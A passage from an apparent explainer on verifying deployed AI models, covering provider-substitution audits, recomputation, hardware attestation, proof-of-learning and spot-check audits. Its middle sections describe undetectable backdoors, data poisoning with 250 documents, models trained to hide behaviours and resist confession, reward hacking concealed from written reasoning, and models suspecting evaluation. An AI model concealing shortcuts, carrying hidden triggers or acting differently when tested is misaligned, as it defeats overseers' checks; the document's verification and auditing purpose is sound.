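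The most effective form of the test lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where their tokens match. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, it detected quantisation or hidden watermarks 77.4 per cent of the time at the median, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It also detected small amounts of extra training more than half the time, after as few as 42 weight updates. That suggests an outsider might have some chance of telling checkpoint 41,500 from 41,000, although the size of the difference would depend on what the model learned in between.

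Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than $1 per service. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those produced by the weights Meta had published, and some differed more than a different model's answers would have. The test does not show the cause, which might be a provider's attempt to save money or a mistake in its software.

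Later studies found the method less dependable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the method detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20 per cent of the time, and often did no better than chance. Two genuine copies of the same model could also look quite different if they ran on different serving software, which raises the risk of accusing an honest provider.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for both problems. It is designed for a provider that sends only a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model, so that most answers are genuine. The auditor needs the weights of the model that the provider claims to run. The auditor scores each answer by how improbable its tokens are under that model, compared with what is normal for the model's own answers. An unusual temperature or an honest difference in settings shifts all the scores together, so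 the auditor first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. The auditor then counts the answers whose scores are still more than three standard deviations too high. In one setup, more than seven such answers out of 200 counted as evidence of substitution.

The researchers set the limit of seven by running the real model in 18 configurations they considered legitimate and taking the most lenient result. On 26 honest commercial services, the test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. Adapted versions of two earlier tests, including Gao and colleagues', never detected a 10 per cent substitution when held to the same standard. The table shows how often the new test succeeded with 200 short answers from a service that claimed to run Qwen3.8-27B, an open model. The researchers built the mixtures in the table themselves from real answers.

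| Model secretly used | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a cheaper relative | 23% | 73% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an unrelated model | 76% | 100% | 100% |

An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took up to eight minutes on one GPU. But the previous version of the model, the case closest to deploying the wrong checkpoint, was hard to detect. The test almost never found it when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform. When the answers were short, the test also let through services that ran the model at 4-bit precision. It flagged a service that openly added its own system prompt in 79 to 99 per cent of audits, so it can reveal a hidden prompt but can't distinguish one from a substituted model.

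For a closed model such as Claude, outsiders have no weights to compare with. *KBF* (2026) solves part of this problem by comparing a reseller's service with the developer's official one, using questions at the edge of what the model knows. A customer can learn that the reseller is cheating, but must take the official service on trust. If the developer changes the official service and the reseller passes the change on, the two services will still match.

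### Recomputing a sample of answers

A stronger check is to run the same input through a trusted copy and compare the answers, but they often differ even when the model is the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the type of chip and on how many other users the server is handling. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the highest-scoring token.

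Their method allows for this noise but removes the other source of variation, the random choice of tokens. Much serving software makes that choice by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them exactly. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. The score for one position is

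(ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_p + T·g_p),

where ℓ is the model's score for a token, g its random number and T the temperature, with v for the verifier's token and p for the provider's. If the two tokens are the same, the result is zero. If the verifier's token had a total of 9.31 and the provider's 9.30, the gap of 0.01 could easily be rounding. A gap of 3 would be hard to explain that way. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with that of honest runs.

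More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method separated a 4-bit model from the 16-bit original almost perfectly after 300 tokens, or about a page of text. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect rounding of the working memory alone. Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a fault, comparable to Anthropic's third, in which the software ignored the model's scores for one token in a hundred. When one model's honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types, the standard score missed the mildest version of this fault and a small change in sampling temperature, but a score that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected both.

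The provider does no extra computing. The verifier can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the provider wrote it, so rechecking one answer in a hundred would add roughly a third of one per cent or less to the total computing. Cheating is also harder when the verifier knows the seed. A provider with a quantised model could defeat a simpler test, based on average surprise, by adjusting the model's temperature, but this did not defeat the test that used the seed.

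Newer work may remove the need for statistics on some hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting a model's exact output on four types of NVIDIA GPU, if the operator discloses certain details of how it ran the computation. The check then becomes pass or fail. The method does not cover Amazon's chips or Google's TPUs, which also run Claude.

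The verifier still needs the weights and the seed, so for a closed model the verifier would have to be the company itself, a regulator or an auditor with special access. The verifier also needs the full prompt. Every recomputed answer would have matched if xAI had given an auditor Grok's July prompt with the deprecated instructions included. With only the published version, the answers would probably have diverged, and the auditor would have known that something was missing.

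Cryptographic proofs could in principle let a company convince outsiders that it is running the signed model without showing them the weights. The company publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that an answer came from those weights. The obstacle has been computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days. *IMMACULATE* (2026) therefore has the server prove only a selection of answers, and only that the computed numbers stayed within a permitted distance of the full-precision model's.

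*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) warns that proving a standardised replay of a computation is not evidence that the original run took place. A provider could answer a customer using one model and later prove a computation on another, unless the proof ties the replay to the answer the customer received.

### Asking the hardware

In the remaining approach, the server's chip reports what it is running. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter from outside. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer's device checks that signature, compares the hashes with a list of approved ones and sends its data only if they match. This attests to the running machine, whereas a signed manifest covers only the files delivered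 to it.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses this principle to handle AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in Apple's public log can read it. Outside researchers can inspect the logged software. Apple's main purpose was privacy, but the same arrangement would let a customer confirm that a server was running an approved release.

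Protected hardware can also help when a model's weights are closed. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes of the intermediate results while it trains or runs a model. A client later picks some of the steps and repeats them inside a trusted execution environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the record, and matching numbers, within a tolerance for rounding, show that the provider did the calculation correctly. Repeating more steps takes more work, which the client can spread over several machines.

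Attestation compares hashes, which either match or don't, so it has no statistical error rate like those of the output tests. But the customer has to trust that the chip's maker has kept its keys safe and that the operator, who has physical access to the machine, hasn't found a way to tamper with the chip. Someone must also have checked the approved software. If Anthropic's servers had attested their code in August 2025, the attestation would have correctly identified the version they were running without revealing that its token-picking step was faulty.

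The hashes also cover only what the chip measures. If an attested server had fetched its system prompt from an ordinary database, a customer who checked the server on the morning of May 14 would have found the approved program running, because the change was in the prompt.

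## Which risks from training can tests of the finished model miss?

Anyone who reads the Deficit Reduction Act can see that Medicare will pay for certain equipment for 13 months, but nobody can yet tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. An engineer can open the file for checkpoint 41,000, look at any number in it and confirm the file's hash, and still not know whether the model will refuse a dangerous request.

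Developers therefore learn what a model does mainly by running it, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and many real prompts are thousands of tokens long. Tests are a good guide to behaviour that appears often or in situations the testers thought of, but they are likely to miss behaviour that training has tied to some rare input. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI systems will always behave as intended.

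### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A backdoor is a hidden way of making a model misbehave when its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that for some models no practical test can reveal a backdoor. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it has set aside for testing. But the company could keep a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

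In the formal definition, honest training produces a model h that answers either +1 or −1, which could stand for approving or refusing a loan. Dishonest training produces a model h̃ together with a key. Given the key and any input x, a second program finds a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

so the answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if no program that runs in a reasonable time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing.

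How much the researchers could prove depends on what the investigator is allowed to see. For any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), an investigator who can only send inputs and read the answers could not find even one input on which the original and the backdoored model disagree. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, and companies already rely on these to sign weights. An investigator who can open the model's files has a better chance of finding the backdoor. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signature-checking machinery inside such a model is easy to discover in its weights.

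Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model, even an investigator with all the weights and all the training data could not detect a backdoor. One kind uses random Fourier features, a method that passes the data through randomly chosen wave functions before learning from it. The other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both cases, the dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. An auditor of the training process would therefore miss the backdoor if they checked only the code and data, and would have to check the random numbers too.

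The proofs show that any program able to detect the backdoor could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer. For the random-features model, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, it is the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of points that are all linked to one another in a network whose other links are random. If someone found a fast way to solve one of these problems, the corresponding guarantee would no longer hold.

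Goldwasser and colleagues also looked for ways to disable a backdoor without first detecting it. Adding random noise to every input can mask the trigger, but the user has to know roughly how large the trigger's changes might be, and a developer who knows what noise to expect can plan for it. A user could also train the model a little more to try to disrupt the backdoor, but the researchers showed that signature-based backdoors can survive this.

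### Later proofs and experiments

The 2022 results do not cover large language models. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, also report a weakness in the lattice-based version, which they credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model even more effectively than those made with the key, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives its owner no special power.

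Their own construction does give the owner such power, and it works for networks with many layers. The key is a list of numbers z. When the owner adds z to an input x, the model M gives almost the same output as before:

‖M(x + z) − M(x)‖ ≤ δ.

The bars stand for the distance between the two outputs, and δ is very small. In a demonstration with pictures of clothing, the researchers altered a picture of an ankle boot in this way. The network's outputs for the original and the altered picture were much closer together than its outputs for the original and another ankle boot. An attacker could use such pairs to evade a system meant to detect the difference.

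The proof applies only under three conditions. The network's first layer must compress n input numbers into a smaller set of m numbers, using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must not stretch or shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Large language models do not meet the first condition, because training normally changes their first layer along with the rest.

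Within these limits, the guarantee is stronger than the one from 2022, because it holds even against an investigator with unlimited computing power. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best possible test could flag backdoored models more often than honest ones by at most about √(m/n). If the first layer compressed a million numbers (n) into 100 (m), the difference would be about one percentage point. The advantage that the key gives its owner grows roughly as 2^(n/m).

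Honest and dishonest training could produce exactly the same model file, with the same hash. Even an honest model of this type contains pairs of inputs that the network confuses, although under standard cryptographic assumptions nobody can find them in a reasonable time. The dishonest developer differs from the honest one only in knowing some of these pairs, and inspecting the weights can't reveal whether a developer knows them.

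A 2024 proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a class of language models. But according to Bogdanov and colleagues, it relies on cryptography that is still far too inefficient for practical use, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits.

Eggen and colleagues used a related method to plant a backdoor in two widely used types of image classifier, ResNet and Vision Transformer. The backdoor worked reliably and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. None of the five established defences they tested disabled it without making the model unusable. They argue that any trained network already has internal directions that separate one category from another, so an attacker can exploit these directions without adding anything foreign. But they only conjecture that nobody could detect the backdoor in practice, and they consider only cases in which the investigator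 has no clean copy of the model for comparison.

The method alters the weights after training has finished, so a clean copy would make the change much easier to detect. If a company signed the model before the alteration, comparing hashes would expose the change immediately, even if nobody understood what it did. If the company signed the model afterwards, later checks would only confirm that users had the signed version, which would already contain the backdoor.

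### A few hundred documents among billions of words

An honest developer can also end up with a backdoored model. Companies train language models on vast amounts of text from the public web, and an outsider can plant text there in the hope that a model will learn from it, which is called data poisoning. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

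Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other organisations tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training.

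One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but with 250 the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers counted the backdoor as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict, by more than 50. By the end of training, the 250 documents produced rises above 200. For the largest models, those documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text, or about one token in 620,000.

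In a second set of experiments, the team continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Again, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Phrases that resembled the trigger generally did not cause a switch, so a tester who came close to the right phrase would usually have had no warning.

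In the experiment most relevant to a release decision, the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Without the trigger, the model went on refusing, so a release board that saw only ordinary refusal tests would have had no reason to withhold its signature.

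The language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable when the team trained the poisoned Pythia models for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, at a rate that varied with how the poisoned text had been mixed in. Since developers train a model extensively after pretraining, some backdoors may weaken before release. The models were small by current standards and the hidden behaviours were simple, so the study does not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour in a frontier model.

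Investigators who suspect a particular phrase can search for it in the training data if they have a copy. If they have only the finished model, they have to guess the phrase and try it.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

Searching the training data helps only if the harmful content is visible there. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues largely followed the original experiment. They instructed a model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned another copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The second copy never saw the instruction, and an auditor who read all its fine-tuning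 data would have found only numbers, yet it became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

Nief and colleagues found the effect to be fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. The preference transferred most strongly with an intermediate number of extra weights, and the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had reliably produced it in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

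The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one case, the researchers passed a preference for wolves to Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, under a system prompt identifying it as ChatGPT. When they asked about its favourite animal under the same prompt, 97.9 per cent of its answers mentioned wolves. Under Qwen's default prompt, only 0.9 per cent did. Before this training, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

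The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. That makes deliberate use less worrying, but it also makes the trait easier for a tester to miss. Anyone who tested the wolf model with Qwen's default prompt would have thought that training had reduced its preference for wolves. A company that later changed the prompt could bring out the preference without altering the weights, so the signature on the weights would remain valid.

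Nief and colleagues also traced the effect inside the model. They switched the extra weights on and off for individual words as the model read its prompt. For cats and eagles, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the preference, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little of it. This was a success for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, but they knew which preference they were looking for and had the original weights and the extra weights separately. An investigator who received only the finished model would have neither advantage.

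### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested how well an auditor does without knowing what to look for. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring a particular country. They made four versions for each behaviour by combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of discouraging confession.

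The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could talk to the model under investigation and usually had one other tool. After producing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited each model 16 times with each tool. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Reads or changes the model's internals? | Successful audits |
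|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | No | 53.2% |
| Having the model finish an answer already begun, with prompts from a helper model | No | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal state towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

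Ordinary conversation was enough to find some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, because the models displayed them in everyday answers. How well a tool worked also depended on the behaviour. Without extra tools, the agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. With the Petri transcripts, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 audits and the deference in 41. A company that relied on a single method could therefore miss a behaviour that another method would have found quite easily.

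The best methods did not need access to the weights. The helper model wrote many varied prompts, and taking the tested model out of its usual assistant role may have brought out things it would otherwise conceal. Five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one of the easier groups of models, but made almost no difference on models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations.

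The low scores were partly due to the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence without improving the result, because the agent used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to turn it into the right guess. A stronger auditor might get more from the same tools, so the scores are not an upper limit on what access to weights can achieve.

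How the researchers trained the hidden behaviour made more difference. When they used written documents describing it, the best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits, even against the stronger training to resist confession. The same kind of tool helped much less when they used example conversations, and most of that improvement vanished against the stronger training. The underlying model, the list of behaviours and the auditor were the same in both cases.

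This makes a search that finds nothing hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how the developer trained the model. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 85 per cent of hidden behaviours, a model that passes has a 1.6 per cent chance of having one. If it finds only 35 per cent, the chance is 6.7 per cent, about four times as high. An auditor who has only the finished model may not know which detection rate is closer to the truth.

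The real uncertainty is greater, because every model in AuditBench had something to find and the agent always made ten guesses, so the success rates do not show how often it would report a problem in a normal model. The researchers also did not have to discover the behaviours by accident, as a company would with a fault that nobody intended. Models may also suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internals linked such a suspicion to a choice the model made. It adds that the company gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

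### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Testers read it for signs of trouble, particularly reward hacking, which means getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to repair a program might alter the test that the program keeps failing. The altered test may be hard to spot in a long answer, but the plan will often appear in the model's reasoning.

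*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a mistake at Google that made this kind of evidence less reliable. In one training run, the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, so training could reduce the penalty by teaching the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, even if it still took them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that language associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the beginning to 36.4 per cent by the end. In a comparable run after Google had stopped exposing the reasoning in this way, mentions of hacking stayed roughly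 constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small, and no production model came from it.

A tester who had only the final version and searched its reasoning for admissions would have missed about 36 of every 100 shortcuts, compared with 11 at the start of training. Comparing it with an early checkpoint in the same way would have been even more misleading. Mentions of hacking had fallen by more than half, so the tester would naturally have concluded that training had made the model more honest.

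A more careful tester who examined the solutions as well as the reasoning would have found many of the shortcuts and seen that the model often failed to mention them. The tester would still not have known why, and the reason affects how far the model's reasoning can be trusted in other tests. A release board that knew training had penalised what the model wrote about its plans would have grounds to discount every safety test that depended on reading those plans. Google could identify the likely cause because it had the history of the run and a comparable run without the mistake. A tester could not have reconstructed either from the final weights.

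## Can the development process itself be verified?

Software companies faced this problem before AI developers did, because a program can have a genuine signature and still contain something its makers never wrote. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the computer. The company signs and ships those instructions. If somebody tampers with the translation, the source code still looks clean and the signature is still valid, but customers run a program that nobody approved.

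Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an extreme case in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He had altered a compiler so that whenever it translated Unix's login program, it added a hidden way in for him. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he added a second change, summarised in *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"*, that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it translated a new version of itself. Thompson could then remove both changes from the source code, and every later compiler would still contain them. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes his conclusion: "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

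The best-known real case is the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software was used to manage networks at many large organisations, including much of the US government. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the intruders first tried their method with test code, which went out to customers in an October 2019 update. By February 2020 they were using a tool called Sunspot to insert a backdoor as SolarWinds built the program, which the company then signed. Pearce's *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, dates the first deliveries of the backdoored software to March 2020. The security company FireEye revealed the attack that December.

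A customer who checked the signature on Orion would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds. But attackers had tampered with the software after programmers reviewed the code and before the company signed the file, much as the clause in *Harwood* disappeared between the vote and the signing.

### Signed records of each step

One response is to sign every step of the work as well as the finished product. *in-toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) presents a system of the same name for doing this. The project owner signs a plan that lists the steps, the people or machines allowed to carry out each one, and how files pass between them. Whoever carries out a step signs a record with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. Before installing the program, a user's software checks that the right parties signed and that the files leaving each step are the ones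 that entered the next.

Torres-Arias and colleagues used 30 past attacks on software supply chains to demonstrate the system. It easily detects a file swapped between two steps, because the hashes no longer match. A compromised machine that is allowed to carry out a step is harder to catch. A compromised build server, like the one at SolarWinds, could take in clean source code, produce a malicious program and sign an accurate record of both hashes.

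SLSA, a set of security levels for software, grades how far a user can rely on such records. The table follows SLSA's *Build* track, which covers the step that turns source code into a finished package.

| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
| L1 | A record of how the producer built the package | Catches mistakes, but is "trivial to bypass or forge" |
| L2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Prevents tampering after the build |
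| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing keys out of their reach | Prevents tampering during the build |

These levels apply to AI quite well if the training run is treated as the build. A training cluster can hash its data, code and starting weights and sign a record that links them to the final checkpoint. But the higher levels depend on separating the people making the product from the platform that records how they made it. An AI company that owns its cluster controls both, so an outsider who relied on its level 3 record would still be trusting the company.

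### Rebuilding the same bytes

Another response is to repeat the build. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code can recreate bit-for-bit identical copies of the result. They usually also need instructions and details of the build environment. If SolarWinds' customers had been able to rebuild Orion on a clean machine, they would probably have got a different file and known that something was wrong. Rebuilding would not have exposed Thompson's compiler if everyone had used a copy of it, because they would all have produced the same altered program.

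Reproducibility takes deliberate effort even for ordinary software. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) explains that the developers of the programming language Go had to remove ten sources of variation, including where files were stored on the builder's computer. They finished in August 2023. Since then, Andrew Ayer, an independent programmer, has rebuilt more than 2,672 releases of Go's tools, and all of them have matched.

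In AI, the training data and code would take the place of source code, and an outsider could repeat the training run to check whether it produces a model with the same hash as the signed one. Repeating the full run is rarely practical. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) pointed out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that reran every developer's training would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

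Even with unlimited money, the second run would usually end with different weights, because of the same rounding differences that affect recomputed answers. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, does the same again and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds up to 101. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so these small differences can grow.

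*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes further causes. Some chips round once when calculating a × b + c, and others round twice. Some treat extremely small numbers as zero. The same seed can produce different random numbers on different makes of chip.

If the seed itself changes, the weights will differ far more, although neither run is wrong. *SciCheck* (2026) concludes that a whole training run has no single correct result to compare with. But a verifier with the exact starting weights and data can repeat a few steps and expect almost the same result. Most methods of checking training depend on this.

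### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a company to prove that it trained a model if someone else steals the weights and claims them. The company saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, a list of the data used in each step and hashes of that data. It then encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a date.

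The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. If the trainer began with an existing model, that model needs a proof of its own. The verifier then measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and selects the few largest moves in each epoch, which is one pass through the data. For each of these, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint W_t, repeats the k steps to obtain W′_{t+k}, and accepts the result if

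d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ δ,

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and δ is an allowance for rounding. Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because they expected a forger's shortcuts to show up there.

A hypothetical training run has ten epochs of 1,000 steps each. If the trainer saves a checkpoint every 20 steps and the verifier checks the five largest weight changes between checkpoints in each epoch, the verifier repeats 1,000 of the 10,000 steps. The trainer has to keep 500 checkpoints, which would take up 70 terabytes for a 140-gigabyte model. Saving checkpoints less often would reduce the storage, but each check would take longer and need a larger allowance for error.

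A year later, all seven of the original researchers and a new colleague showed that the method was insecure. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) produced false proofs with a fraction of the computation that earlier attacks needed. One weakness was the allowance δ, because a forger can make up checkpoints that differ from genuine ones by less than the verifier tolerates. Another was the rule of checking the largest moves, because a forger who knows the rule can make those moves genuine and fake the others. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a method secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

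The method's original purpose also limits what it can show about a release. It was meant to stop a thief who had spent less on computing than the real trainer, but a release authority worries about the real trainer, who has all the checkpoints and enough computing power to train the model twice.

### Checking what a model learned from

Choi and colleagues addressed this harder case with a scheme in which the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then tests whether the data could have produced those checkpoints. They called this a proof of training data but acknowledged that their tests were heuristics without a mathematical guarantee.

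One test relies on a model's tendency to remember best what it has just read. For a piece of text d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. If the loss averages 3.2 on unseen text and is 2.9 on one passage, that passage scores 0.3. The score usually peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on the passage, then fades. If a developer invents a checkpoint by averaging two real ones, the expected peak is missing. The verifier can look for it using only 1 per cent of the data.

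The scheme also takes away most of the developer's freedom to choose the random numbers. The software hashes the whole dataset to produce the seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one document would change both, so a dishonest developer could not easily find a harmless-looking dataset that led to the same model. This would probably also hinder the backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues that depend on tampering with random numbers.

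The new tests took 1.3 per cent as much computation as the training. Choi and colleagues tried them on GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and on versions of Pythia with up to a billion. They detected two training runs joined together and data that the developer claimed to have used but left out. Secretly added data was harder to detect. When the researchers added 5 per cent extra text, taken from computer code, to one segment of the run, the memorisation test missed it, because a verifier can't test for documents nobody has disclosed. But the weights moved unusually far in that segment, and rerunning it confirmed the problem.

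Choi and colleagues warned that their scheme would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so it could not detect backdoors. Two years later, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents. The scheme also does not work for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily, because the model generates much of its own data during training and nobody can hash that data in advance.

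### How many segments to rerun

The rule that Jia and colleagues used told a forger where the verifier would look. A safer approach is to make the developer commit to the whole record by publishing its hashes, and only then choose segments at random. If the run has n segments, m of them altered, and the verifier reruns k, the chance of catching at least one altered segment is

P = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k),

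where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that the verifier misses every altered segment.

Suppose a run has 200 segments and the verifier reruns ten. If one segment is altered, the chance of catching it is 10 in 200, or 5 per cent. If five are altered, the developer escapes only if all five are among the 190 segments the verifier skips. The chance of that is 190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × 187/197 × 186/196, or about 77 per cent, so the verifier catches at least one about 23 per cent of the time. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the percentages in the middle column of this table, and the last column follows from the same formula.

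| Altered segments out of 200 | Chance of detection with 10 reruns | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 190 |
| 5 | 22.83% | 90 |
| 10 | 40.85% | 51 |

If cheating is widespread, spot-checking a large run takes much less computation than rerunning all of it. When 5 per cent of the segments are altered, rerunning 59 segments gives a 95 per cent chance of detection, even if there are a million segments. *IMMACULATE* relies on the same fact to check a model's answers. But if only one of the million segments is altered, the chance of finding it with 59 reruns is about one in 17,000.

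Tampering with one segment of training can affect everything that follows, yet the later segments will all pass verification. Each rerun starts from a saved checkpoint, and if that checkpoint already contains the effect of the tampering, honest training from there will reproduce the next checkpoint exactly. To detect the tampering, the verifier has to rerun the segment where it happened.

Xia and colleagues tried to improve the odds by focusing on steps that looked unusual, such as those with a sudden change in the loss. Their system is for a customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model. In tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, the group of most suspicious steps contained 9 of the 15 with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 in which the company had skipped an update. On a smaller model, audits took 49 and 67 per cent less time than purely random checks in two cases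 involving learning rates, but 38 per cent more when skipped updates fell outside the suspicious group. The researchers decided how many steps to check using their knowledge of the attacks, which a real auditor would not have.

### Training runs that others can repeat exactly

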